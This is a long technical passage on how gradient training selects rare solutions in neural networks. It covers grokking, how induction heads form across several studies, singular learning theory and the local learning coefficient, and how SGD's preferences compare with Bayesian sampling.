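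### Rare among all networks, common among those that fit

A random network gets about one in 113 sums right in addition modulo 113, so a network that gets all 12,769 right must be extremely rare, although nobody has measured how rare. Nanda and colleagues consistently produced such networks through training. Grokking is therefore a clear case of training making something very rare among random networks the usual outcome.

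Grokking is not evidence that training favours something rare among the networks that fit. If Zhang and colleagues' volume estimates carry over to the initialization distribution, general solutions make up most of P_B for these tasks when half the table is available, so their amplification ratio can't exceed 2. If we stopped every run as soon as it fitted the training data, as Mingard and colleagues usually did, the ratio would be close to zero, since almost none of the networks would have generalized yet. During the plateau, training makes memorizing networks much more common than random sampling would.

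That bound applies to general solutions as a group. A network can perform the same addition using many different sets of frequencies, and none of these experiments compared how often each set arises in training versus random sampling.

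## Induction heads and other circuits built from several parts

Like the circuit that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition, many circuits in language models have several steps. The induction head, a well-studied example, continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every earlier token and adds up information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. A head "attends to" the tokens with the largest weights.

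Suppose the text so far is "blue door near blue". An induction head predicts "door" in three steps:

1. Marking: a head in an early layer, called a previous-token head, attaches to each token a record of the token before it. "Door" gets the mark "after blue".
2. Matching: a head in a later layer compares the final "blue" with these marks and attends to "door", because its mark matches.
3. Copying: the same head passes "door" to the output, which makes it a more likely prediction.

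The meaning of the words plays no part, so the circuit also works for pairs of tokens that never appeared together in training.

### Why half a circuit helps so little

The later head has nothing to match without the marks, and no other part uses the marks to copy. A simple model treats the circuit's strength as the product of each part's overlap with its finished form. If two parts each start with an overlap of 0.01, the circuit starts at a strength of 10^-4. Completing one part raises the strength only to 0.01. If the loss is the squared distance from full strength, the loss falls by only about 2%, but the gradient on the other part becomes about 100 times larger.

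Every additional part makes the wait longer. With very small steps of gradient descent, a circuit with three parts reaches half its full strength after these times:

| Parts still at 0.01 | Starting strength | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 10^-4 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 10^-6 | 99 |

Random initialization almost never produces both parts of a two-part circuit. If each part needs a vector of 10,000 weights to point in a particular direction, the probability that two independent parts both start with an overlap above 0.9 with those directions is below one in 10^7,200.

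Measurements also show that random networks lack the circuit. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, gave models a sequence of 128 random tokens twice in a row and measured how much each head attended to the token that an induction head would copy. Attention spread evenly over 128 tokens would score about 0.008. Randomly initialized models scored about 0.006, and the study counts a head as an induction head only above 0.3.

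### Abrupt formation in language models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts, as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in models with at least two layers, then stayed about the same. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models came 1 to 2% of the way through training. One-layer models formed no induction heads and never gained much in-context learning.

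The models' predictions changed as one would expect from copying. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

Two interventions by Olsson and colleagues give stronger evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning. They changed the architecture so that each head could match on a mixture of a token and the one before it, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. They also removed individual heads from small trained models and found that, in models without feed-forward layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

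Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their largest models, so the evidence there is mainly correlational. As an alternative explanation, they suggest that models might learn at this point in training to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time.

Random networks practically never contain induction heads, but training makes them a standard part of language models. The amplification ratio could still be modest, because induction heads might also be common in the sampling posterior. A random network that predicted text as well as a trained one would probably also need some way to exploit repetition. We can't check this directly, because sampling such networks would take far more computation than any computer can provide.

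### Supplying one part at a time

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of the circuit delay its formation. Their networks saw two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then had to label a third character that matched one of the first two. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so a network could not memorize them. Two-layer networks first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. After a plateau, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

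Singh and colleagues then used a method they call clamping. They fixed some of the circuit's computations in their finished form from the first step of training and let the network learn the rest. For simplicity, they allowed only one head in the second layer.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Marking, matching and copying | Abruptly, over about 200,000 iterations |
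| Marking | Matching and copying | Abruptly, over about 75,000 |
| Copying | Marking and matching | Short plateau, then abruptly, over about 50,000 |
| Marking and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Marking and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

As the product model predicts, the loss falls smoothly when only one part is missing and abruptly when several have to develop together. Supplying the previous-token head's attention pattern but not its output barely changed the shape of the loss curve.

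Singh and colleagues found that copying can be the bottleneck, although many researchers had assumed it was easy and earlier explanations had concentrated on marking and matching. When the team increased the number of possible labels, copying took much longer to learn but matching did not. Increasing the number of character classes slowed the learning of matching instead. Both changes delayed the complete circuit.

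The full network had eight heads in its second layer, and all of them developed some induction behaviour. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and keeping only that head gave 98% accuracy. Each head could also learn the task as the only one in that layer, though more slowly than the full network. A network can therefore build the circuit in many places and does not depend on a favourable initialization in any particular one.

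### Weak, unconnected or absent

A test for the finished circuit can give a score near zero in three situations. The parts may all be present but weak, as in the product model. They may work well but lack a connection that lets one use another's output. Or they may be absent, with every relevant weight at zero.

In the product model, a circuit that is absent at initialization never forms, because the gradient on each part is proportional to the other parts. But Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that training can build an attention circuit called an induction head from weights that are all exactly zero. Their simplified two-layer transformer sees N items with their labels and has to give the label of one of the items.

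With zero weights, an attention head doesn't output zero. It attends equally to all the tokens available to it, and this average contains a little of the correct answer. Training then builds the circuit in reverse order:

1. Copying develops first. The average includes the correct label, so passing it to the output lowers the loss slightly. This takes time proportional to N.
2. Matching develops next. Each label's average over earlier tokens already contains a faint trace of its own item, which the second layer can use. This takes time proportional to N².
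3. Marking develops last. With the other two parts in place, the first layer receives a strong gradient to attend to the preceding token.

Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the process take about four times as long when N is large. Muşat and colleagues proved this for a version in which only three quantities can change, one for each part, and all items and labels are perfectly distinct. When they trained all the weights, the same three quantities grew in much the same way. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) measured a similar relationship in another recall task, where the length of the plateau grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25.

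The first weak signal comes from the design of attention, so every network has it, whatever its random initial weights. This differs from the lottery ticket hypothesis, in which the head start comes from lucky initial weights.

Fittschen and colleagues tested what happens when some parts are present without the others. They trained a 12-layer language model on 100 million words of English, then transplanted pieces of it into a randomly initialized model with a new vocabulary. They trained this new model on another 30 million words and compared it with one that had inherited all the internal layers.

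| Transplanted pieces | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| First layer | 14% |
| Two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 15% |
| First layer and four induction heads | 39% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% |
| First layer and all six heads | 79% |
| First layer and six random heads from the same layers | 37% |

The first layer and the six heads together gave 79%, far more than the 29% sum of their separate benefits. The heads depend on the first layer because it adds a constant signal to every token. A previous-token head must attend based on position alone, and it needs this signal to do that. Without the signal, the transplanted heads can't work properly even though they are intact.

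With the first layer in place, the two previous-token heads alone gave most of the benefit, presumably because the new model could then learn the remaining parts quickly. The four induction heads helped barely more than random heads.

Fittschen and colleagues also wrote the circuit by hand into a randomly initialized model, without copying any trained weights. This model did as well as the one that started with all the copied weights, so the benefit came from the circuit and not from knowledge of English hidden in those weights.

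Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a similar missing connection in ordinary training. They used saved checkpoints of the Pythia models to find when a model learned to continue a repeated string. They then took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after that point and inserted them into the previous checkpoint. The earlier model could then do most of what the later one did, so it had been nearly able to do the task and had lacked mainly the right attention patterns.

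### Simpler solutions that come first

A network can learn a simpler solution while a circuit's parts are still weak. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences made from two or three distinct symbols. Each sequence had its own random probabilities for which symbol would follow the current one. The best strategy is to count what has followed the current symbol so far, which requires an induction head that averages over all earlier matches.

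The networks first gave every symbol the same probability, then predicted each symbol according to how often it had appeared in the sequence, and finally switched suddenly to the best strategy.

The middle stage seems to have delayed the last one. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that overall symbol frequencies carried no information, the networks found the best strategy much faster, even when tested on the original kind of data. The middle stage's strategy lowers the loss without helping to build the circuit, unlike the partial solutions of the staircase functions. In a simplified model, Edelman and colleagues found that the first layer initially leans towards the current symbol instead of the previous one. It gets a useful gradient only after the second layer has begun to learn matching, which agrees with Muşat and colleagues' order.

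Sometimes memorization and an induction head both fit all the training data. In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) gave networks eight labelled items and asked for the label of a ninth, which belonged to the same class as at least one of the eight. A network could memorize the label of every class, or use an induction head to copy the label from the sequence. Reddy told the two apart by testing with new classes, which only the induction head can handle.

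The solution a network learned depended on the data. Memorization takes longer with more classes or more variation within each class, and both favoured the induction head, as did repeating the relevant class within a sequence. When a few classes were common and many were rare, as with words in natural language, networks memorized the common ones and used the induction head for the rest. Reddy suggests that the two solutions develop independently at different speeds, and that whichever brings the loss near zero first stops the other from developing further.

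Accuracy on new classes rose slowly at first and then abruptly. In the slow phase, networks learned to guess among the eight labels in the sequence instead of all 32. The induction head does not seem to depend on this step, because a reduced model still made the abrupt transition when Reddy prevented its attention head from favouring labels over items. Reddy traces the abruptness to three quantities that the network has to learn one after another, each of which appears in the formula for the next.

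Reddy's task is well suited to measuring the amplification ratio because two different solutions fit the same data. Reddy did not sample random networks, however, so we know which solution training favors under each condition but not whether sampling would favor the same one.

### Does the random seed decide the outcome?

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, usually including the initial weights and the order of the data. Comparing runs with different seeds shows how much of the result depends on chance.

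Where induction heads form in the network depends largely on chance. Fittschen and colleagues trained a model three times from the same random internal layers, changing only the vocabulary, its initial representation and the order of the data. Across the three runs, twelve of the 144 heads became induction heads, each in only one run, so the initial weights of the internal layers did not determine the location. When the model started with a working circuit from earlier training, it kept using the same heads in nearly every case.

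Initial weights had some influence in Singh and colleagues' smaller network. The head that learned fastest on its own was also the first to emerge in the full network, and it became the strongest. The order of the other heads was harder to predict. The second to emerge was among the slowest on its own, so the first may have helped it.

The time of formation is much more predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that induction heads form after about

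574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

updates, where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in a sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates. With 512 sequences, it gives about 780. The formula fitted models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Three seeds gave closely similar times.

The circuit formed earlier with longer sequences here, but later in Muşat and colleagues' task. Aoyama and colleagues explain the difference by noting that longer stretches of ordinary text contain more repeated token pairs and provide more data per update. In an artificial task, a longer sequence may mainly add distracting items.

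Induction heads did not form without enough repetition. In one set of experiments, Aoyama and colleagues controlled how often a token recurred within a sequence and how often the same token followed it again. When recurrences made up 10% of tokens, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 20% of the time or less. Whether the circuit appeared thus depended more on the training data than on the seed.

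Baherwani and colleagues found much more variation between runs. They tested ten versions of each Pythia model, each with different initial weights, on continuing a repeated string. The models learned to do this at widely different times, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten versions of the 160-million-parameter and 410-million-parameter models succeeded, and larger models learned earlier on average.

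The two results may be compatible because the studies measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues tracked the strongest induction head in each model, while Baherwani and colleagues waited for the correct answer to become the model's top prediction on a single prompt. A model can have an induction head that is still too weak to make the correct answer its top prediction on that prompt.

For some abilities, training runs split into clear successes and clear failures. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds per size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs did well and others failed, with few in between. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two heads per layer, and became more common in larger models. A researcher who trained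 one model of each size would see a sudden jump in ability, even though the probability of success rises gradually with size.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split when they replaced the last attention layer and output layer of a pretrained model with random weights and retrained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. With 10% multiple-choice data, the 80 runs of a model with 500 million parameters split into a group that relearned the answer format and a group that didn't. All the runs of a model three times larger relearned it.

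Their grammar experiment bears more directly on which fitting function training selects. Networks learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The example questions fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and the other on word order, so they tested each network on new sentences to see which rule it had learned. With six layers and training text that mostly favoured the structural rule, most of the 80 runs followed it on every test sentence, but some followed the word-order rule every time.

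Both rules can therefore have a substantial P_OPT on the same data. The experiment doesn't show how much the initial weights determine which rule a model learns, since the seeds may also have changed the order of the data. Zhao and colleagues cite Dodge and others (2020), who found that initial weights and data order contributed about equally to differences in performance.

### Circuits that later fade

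A circuit can dominate for part of training and then disappear. In Edelman and colleagues' networks, the strategy based on symbol frequencies lasted through a long plateau before the induction head replaced it. In Singh and colleagues' networks, first-layer heads contributed directly to correct answers early in training, but removing that contribution at the end of training lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

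Induction heads may not be permanent. Singh and others (2023) found that in-context learning can emerge and then vanish if training continues long enough. This was part of the reason Singh and colleagues later studied induction heads, and they connect the finding with tasks that have several competing solutions, such as memorizing labels and reading them from the context.

For such tasks, P_OPT depends heavily on when training stops. With the same data, architecture and initialization distribution, nearly every run could produce in-context learning if stopped at one point, but hardly any would if stopped later.

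## Singular learning theory and the choice between basins

Edelman and colleagues' networks stayed with one solution for a long time before switching to another. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory predicts when a Bayesian learner would make such a switch. A Bayesian learner draws its weights at random, with a probability that depends on their prior density and on how well they fit the data. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but doesn't apply directly to SGD. The theory therefore describes something close to the sampling posterior, and gradient training may lead to different solutions.

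### How quickly volume shrinks near a solution

Suppose the loss has a local minimum at the weights w*. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above that minimum. Watanabe showed that for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Sometimes the volume has an extra factor, a power of ln(1/ε), which changes much more slowly.

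| Loss above the minimum | Volume | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ free between −1 and 1 | 4ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | proportional to ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

Each independent direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, and a direction that leaves the loss unchanged adds nothing. If the loss rises quadratically in all N directions of a model's weight space, λ is N/2. Neural networks usually have lower values because many changes to their weights don't affect their outputs.

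In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) interpret λ as approximately the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to halve ε, once ε is small. If λ = 50, halving ε divides the volume by 2^50, or about 10^15.

A lower λ doesn't guarantee a larger region at every cutoff ε. If one region has volume 10^-6 × ε and another has volume ε³, the first has the lower λ but is smaller when ε is above 0.001.

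### The Bayesian cost of a region

The posterior probability of a region W is proportional to

Z(W) = ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

where the integral covers the region, n is the number of training examples, L_n(w) is the average loss on them, and φ is the prior density. Weights whose loss is 10/n above the region's minimum have their density multiplied by e^-10, or about 0.005%, compared with the best weights. Nearly all the probability therefore comes from weights within a few multiples of 1/n of the minimum, and their volume is roughly c n^-λ. Taking the negative logarithm of Z gives the free energy, which acts as the region's cost:

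F ≈ nL + λ ln n + constant

Here L is the lowest loss in the region. The region with the lowest F has the most posterior probability. The nL term in F reflects how well a region fits the data, and the λ ln n term reflects the geometry of the loss there.

The prior density is part of the constant term, so its influence does not grow with n. If the prior is a thousand times denser in one region than in another, the advantage is ln(1,000), or 6.9, for any amount of data. A λ that is lower by 1 gives an advantage of ln n, which is also 6.9 at 1,000 examples but doubles to 13.8 at a million.

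In a large network, though, the constants can be enormous. Suppose a network has a million weights with a normal prior, and one solution has a weight norm 1% above the typical value. The larger norm multiplies that solution's prior density by about e^-10,000. A λ lower by 1,000 offsets this at around 23,000 examples, but a λ lower by 100 offsets it only at about 10^44. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes the related objection that, although the approximation becomes exact with unlimited data, its errors in high-dimensional networks could be very large at realistic amounts of data.

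The preference for low λ grows with more data because a region also contains weights that only approximate its best function. More data rules out more of these weights, and does so faster in regions with a high λ. This is consistent with the earlier result that more data never changes the relative odds of two functions that both fit perfectly, because that result doesn't cover the approximations.

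### When more data favours the smaller region

Suppose region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A but a λ that is higher by 10, and the constants are equal. B has the lower cost when

0.01n > 10 ln n, or n/ln n > 1,000

which happens at about 9,100 examples.

| Examples | B's gain from better fit | B's cost from higher λ | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | 5 × 10^25 to 1 for A |
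| 5,000 | 50 | 85 | 2 × 10^15 to 1 for A |
| 9,118 | 91 | 91 | even |
| 10,000 | 100 | 92 | 2,700 to 1 for B |
| 20,000 | 200 | 99 | 7 × 10^43 to 1 for B |

At the crossover, the region with loss within 1/n of the minimum is about 40 orders of magnitude smaller in B than in A. A small improvement in fit is enough to outweigh this difference because it is added up over every example. More data can therefore make a tiny region the usual outcome without any gradient training. If training also ended in B, that result would be mostly due to the data, and the amplification ratio could still be close to 1.

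When two regions fit the data equally well, their loss terms cancel, and the region with the lower λ dominates the posterior as the amount of data grows. If their λ values differ by 10, each doubling of the data multiplies the odds in favor of that region by 1,024. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) applies this to a learner that searches for programs and links a program's internal structure to its λ, so two programs that solve the same task can have very different posterior probabilities.

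### Estimating λ

Mathematicians know the exact λ of only a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) presents an algorithm for models with two parameters. For larger networks, Lau and colleagues estimate λ by measuring how much the loss rises when the weights wander:

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Repeatedly take a small gradient step, pull the weights slightly back towards w*, and add equal random noise to each weight.
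3. Average the loss along this path and subtract the loss at w*.
4. Multiply the difference by n/ln n.

The noise in step 2 is scaled so that it raises the average loss by ln n/(2n) along every steep direction of an ordinary bowl, however steep. Each steep direction therefore adds 1/2 to the estimate, and a flat direction adds nothing. With 10,000 examples, an average rise of 0.046 gives an estimate of 50.

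Lau and colleagues found the method accurate on linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which exact values are known. Exact values aren't available for ordinary networks, so the researchers recommend comparing estimates between similar models instead of relying on their absolute size. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* adds that nobody has proved that the sampling converges, and that tuning it can take a lot of computation.

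### A switch that sampling made and training did not

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares Bayesian sampling with SGD on a network small enough for theory to predict the result. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers, then estimates the inputs from those numbers. Only one input is above zero in each example. The network represents each input as an arrow in a plane, and in the best solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A 5-gon leaves out one input, and a 6-gon represents all six.

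| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The sixth arrow fixes three numbers that the 5-gon leaves free: its two coordinates and a bias. Each adds 1/2 to λ. The 6-gon also has larger weights, which cost it 2.75 under the normal prior that Chen and colleagues used. It should therefore overtake the 5-gon when

0.02055n = 1.5 ln n + 2.75

which gives 601 examples. When Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior, the 6-gon took over between 600 and 700. Without the prior term the prediction would have been about 445, so prior density still mattered at this scale.

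They then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, where the formula favours the 6-gon by about 1,700 to 1. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus that matched known polygon solutions, and the estimated λ rose at each drop. But they never saw SGD move from a 5-gon to a 6-gon. They suggest that the two regions may lie far apart or have a barrier of high loss between them, or that the switch may be unlikely at any given step.

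This is direct evidence that SGD can stay in a region where the posterior no longer concentrates. The runs don't measure P_OPT, because they started either near a 4-gon or from posterior samples based on 100 examples, rather than from ordinary random weights.

Chen and colleagues propose that training rarely switches from one solution to another unless the posterior makes the same switch at some amount of data. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Most of the switches they observed fit it, but the analysis was inconclusive for two. The hypothesis concerns which switches are possible, so even if it is true, it doesn't predict what share of runs make them.

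### λ during transformer training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages wherever the estimate briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model.

| Steps | Change in the model |
|---|---|
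| 0 to 900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and begins to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads develop |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

In the second stage, the heads that later formed the induction circuit had already begun to pass information to one another. This precursor to the circuit appeared well before the usual tests of the model's outputs and attention patterns could detect it.

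The estimated λ fell during the third stage. It also fell late in the training of a second transformer, which inferred linear rules from examples in its input. Many weights in that model's final normalization layer went to zero, which made its output insensitive to many other weights. While λ was falling, the model's predictions got worse for unusually large inputs.

In the crossover example, the posterior moves towards higher λ as data accumulate. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that these stages still lack a full explanation. Their evidence is correlational, and they apply the estimator to checkpoints that may not be near a minimum, although λ has no strict definition away from one.

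*Math for AI safety* describes jumps in λ as signs that new internal structure is forming, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses λ to track a network's move from memorizing to generalizing. In both cases, researchers estimate λ for a solution that training has already found. To predict that a rare circuit will dominate, they would need to know its λ, its loss and the constant terms in advance.

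### A conflicting measurement of volume

Estimates of λ in neural networks are below half the number of weights. Yet Scherlis and Belrose's local volume for Pythia 31M shrank with an exponent of roughly half the number of weights, as if nearly every weight mattered.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest two explanations but tested neither. One is that they measured changes in the network's outputs, which may leave fewer directions free than measuring changes in the training loss would. The other is that they weighted the volume by a normal prior, which limits how far a flat direction can extend.

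Their sampling method could also produce this exponent by itself. Suppose only 100 of a network's 1,000 weights affect its behaviour. Almost every random direction changes some of those 100, so the divergence grows with the square of the distance. Making the divergence cutoff a hundred times stricter then shortens each measured distance tenfold. The volume estimate raises that distance to the power 1,000, so it falls by 1,000 orders of magnitude. The true volume falls by only 100 orders if the prior keeps the other 900 weights within fixed limits. The measured exponent is therefore weak evidence against a low λ.

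### Does SGD follow the Bayesian weighting?

Numbers show how far gradient descent departs from the posterior in Scherlis and Belrose's bowl example. Take the loss

L = (10w₁² + w₂²)/2

and start both weights from a bell curve with a spread of 1. With very small steps, gradient descent shrinks the first weight as e^(−10t) and the second as e^(−t). After one unit of time, the spreads are 0.000045 and 0.37, a ratio of about 8,100. After two units the ratio is 66 million. A Bayesian posterior proportional to exp(−L/T), where T is a constant, has spreads in the ratio √10, or 3.2, because it allows each weight to vary until it raises the loss noticeably.

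The ratio reaches 3.2 in the long run when the noise is equal in every direction. If the noise is instead more like SGD's, with variance we assume is proportional to the curvature, both weights end up with the same spread, so the ratio is 1.

Noisy gradient descent can also sample exactly from a Bayesian posterior that differs from P_B. Göring and colleagues derived the posterior it samples when training includes weight decay. The implied prior has variance T/γ, where T is the noise strength and γ is the decay strength. With T = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, whatever distribution the starting weights came from. P_B uses the initialization distribution as its prior, so the two priors match only if someone chooses the settings to make them equal.

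Two results give some reason to expect similar preferences. *Math for AI safety* cites work by Khan and Rue that derives SGD and other optimizers as approximations of a Bayesian update rule. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that noisy gradient descent drifts along connected minima towards points where more directions are flat, and that the pull becomes extremely strong near those points.

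A valley whose width changes can show the same kind of pull. Suppose the valley has 20 steep directions, and the curvature in each falls from 100 at one end to 1 at the other. With equal noise, the weights spread ten times as far in each direction at the flat end. In the long run, the network spends about 10^20 times as much time near the flat end as near the steep end, provided it can get there without crossing a high barrier. Scherlis and Belrose think that real networks would need unrealistically long runs to sample the full posterior.

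Hennick and De Baerdemacker found that the weights of networks trained with SGD spread more slowly late in training than they would under ordinary random motion. Their theory relates this slowdown to λ, and their modified posterior applies within a region where λ is roughly constant. This posterior can explain how SGD moves within a region, but the choice between distant regions depends on what happened earlier in training.

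### Step size and gradient noise

Gradient descent can also fail to stay at a minimum that is too narrow. Near a minimum with loss hw²/2, where h is the curvature, a step of size η changes the weight to

w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

The weight approaches the minimum only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which requires

h < 2/η

With a step size of 0.1, the curvature limit is 20. At a curvature of 19, the weight overshoots the minimum on every step but ends up 10% closer. At a curvature of 21, it ends up 10% further away, so an error takes about 145 steps to grow from one millionth to 1. The real loss is no longer a perfect bowl at some distance from the minimum, so the network may keep oscillating there or move to a flatter region.

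Random batches lower the limit on curvature. Suppose every batch has its minimum at the same point, but each has a curvature of either 0 or 2h with equal probability. Half the steps then leave the weight unchanged, and the others multiply it by 1 − 2ηh. The weight shrinks only if h is below 1/η, so the limit falls from 20 to 10 although the average loss is the same.

Whether gradient descent can settle in a region depends on the curvature in its steepest direction, while the region's volume depends on the curvature in every direction. For example, a network with 1,000 weights might have one region with a curvature of 21 in one direction and 1 in the other 999, and another with a curvature of 19 in every direction. At the same loss cutoff, the first region has over 600 orders of magnitude more volume, but gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 can settle only in the second. The step size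 alone could therefore make a very small region dominate, and changing it could reverse the outcome.

According to the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*, Wang and Roberts (2026) found that the directions of greatest curvature rotate during such instabilities, which helps move the network to flatter regions.

The training recipe also measurably affects λ. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and changed one setting at a time. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) each lowered the estimated λ and raised test accuracy. Most runs reached a training loss near zero, so the difference could not have been seen in the loss. These settings affect P_OPT but not P_B.

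### Is sharpness a property of the function?

A common explanation of why networks generalize is that training finds flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. The usual objection is that the same function can have a flat or a sharp minimum, depending on how the weights represent it. For the network f(x) = abx with the target f(x) = x and the loss (ab − 1)²/2, the greatest curvature at any solution is a² + b². This is 2 when both weights are 1 and about 100 when a = 10 and b = 0.1, yet both settings compute the same function and so generalize equally well. Fan and colleagues cite Dinh and others (2017), who showed that many measures of flatness allow arbitrarily sharp versions of a solution.

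The coefficient λ avoids this problem. It is 1/2 at both settings, and Lau and colleagues proved that no smooth, reversible change of coordinates alters it. But gradient descent does depend on the coordinates. With a step size of 0.1, it can settle at the first setting but not at the second. The objection is therefore a strong one against using sharpness to explain generalization, but sharpness in the actual coordinates still affects where training can end. λ can't predict that effect because it is the same at both settings.

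Flatness is also not a general guide to which solutions are best. In Fan and colleagues' experiments with extra training data, a network trained on 60 MNIST images reached 67.5% test accuracy, while one trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. Yet random changes to the weights had to be larger in the first network to push its loss on those 60 images past the cutoff.

When the data stay the same, flatter solutions tend to be better. Fan and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that lowers the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights. This led to larger low-loss regions than ordinary training and modestly improved test accuracy. Smaller batches had a similar effect.

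Fan and colleagues explain both results by how regions shrink as data accumulate. In their main MNIST network, the greatest distance to the edge of the region that training finds fell roughly as the number of examples to the power −0.18. A thousand times more data reduces this distance to about 28% of its original value, which for a network with 100,000 weights reduces the volume by some 55,000 orders of magnitude. The regions that were largest with little data shrink even faster once new examples contradict them, so a previously small region becomes the largest. Similarly, in the free-energy crossover, the larger region stops dominating because it fits the data worse.

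Modular arithmetic is harder to fit into this account. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs, test accuracy rose sharply and the training loss hardly changed, but the volume around the network steadily shrank. Zhang, Shang and colleagues had found that general solutions fill most of the low-loss space in two similar tasks. Both findings can be true if general solutions occupy many small regions, though the studies also used different networks and measures of volume.

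### Skalse's criticism

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. Skalse's example is a learner with 15 parameters that represents polynomials of degree up to four. We can give a complicated polynomial a lower λ than a simple one by choosing how the parameters determine the polynomial. The learner still satisfies the assumptions of Watanabe's theorems, but it favors the complicated polynomial, which most people would consider less plausible.

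A one-parameter model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model always outputs 7 + b³ and we train it with squared loss. If the right answer is 7, the loss is b⁶, so λ is 1/6. If the right answer is 0, the loss is approximately quadratic near the solution, so λ is 1/2. The number 7 is no simpler than 0, and it has the lower λ only because of the formula for the output.

Skalse therefore considers the important question to be which functions a network's design makes common, the question studied in research on the parameter-function map. Skalse also objects that the theory relies on unlimited data, because classical learning theory already guarantees good generalization in that limit for many kinds of model.

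Daniel Murfet, who worked on λ with Lau, Chen and Hoogland, replied by separating two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than examples can generalize at all, which Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize on real data. Murfet agreed that the theory does not yet answer the second question and that some introductions to the theory had given readers the wrong impression, but thinks it narrows the problem to explaining why λ is low for real networks and real data.

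Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected that λ already depends on the parameter-function map, as well as on the data and the prior. Forré also pointed to Watanabe's result that the expected KL divergence of Bayesian predictions from the truth approaches λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. With λ = 50 and 10,000 examples, that is 0.005 nats. The result does describe generalization, but it applies to Bayesian learning with enough data, and people usually train networks with SGD.

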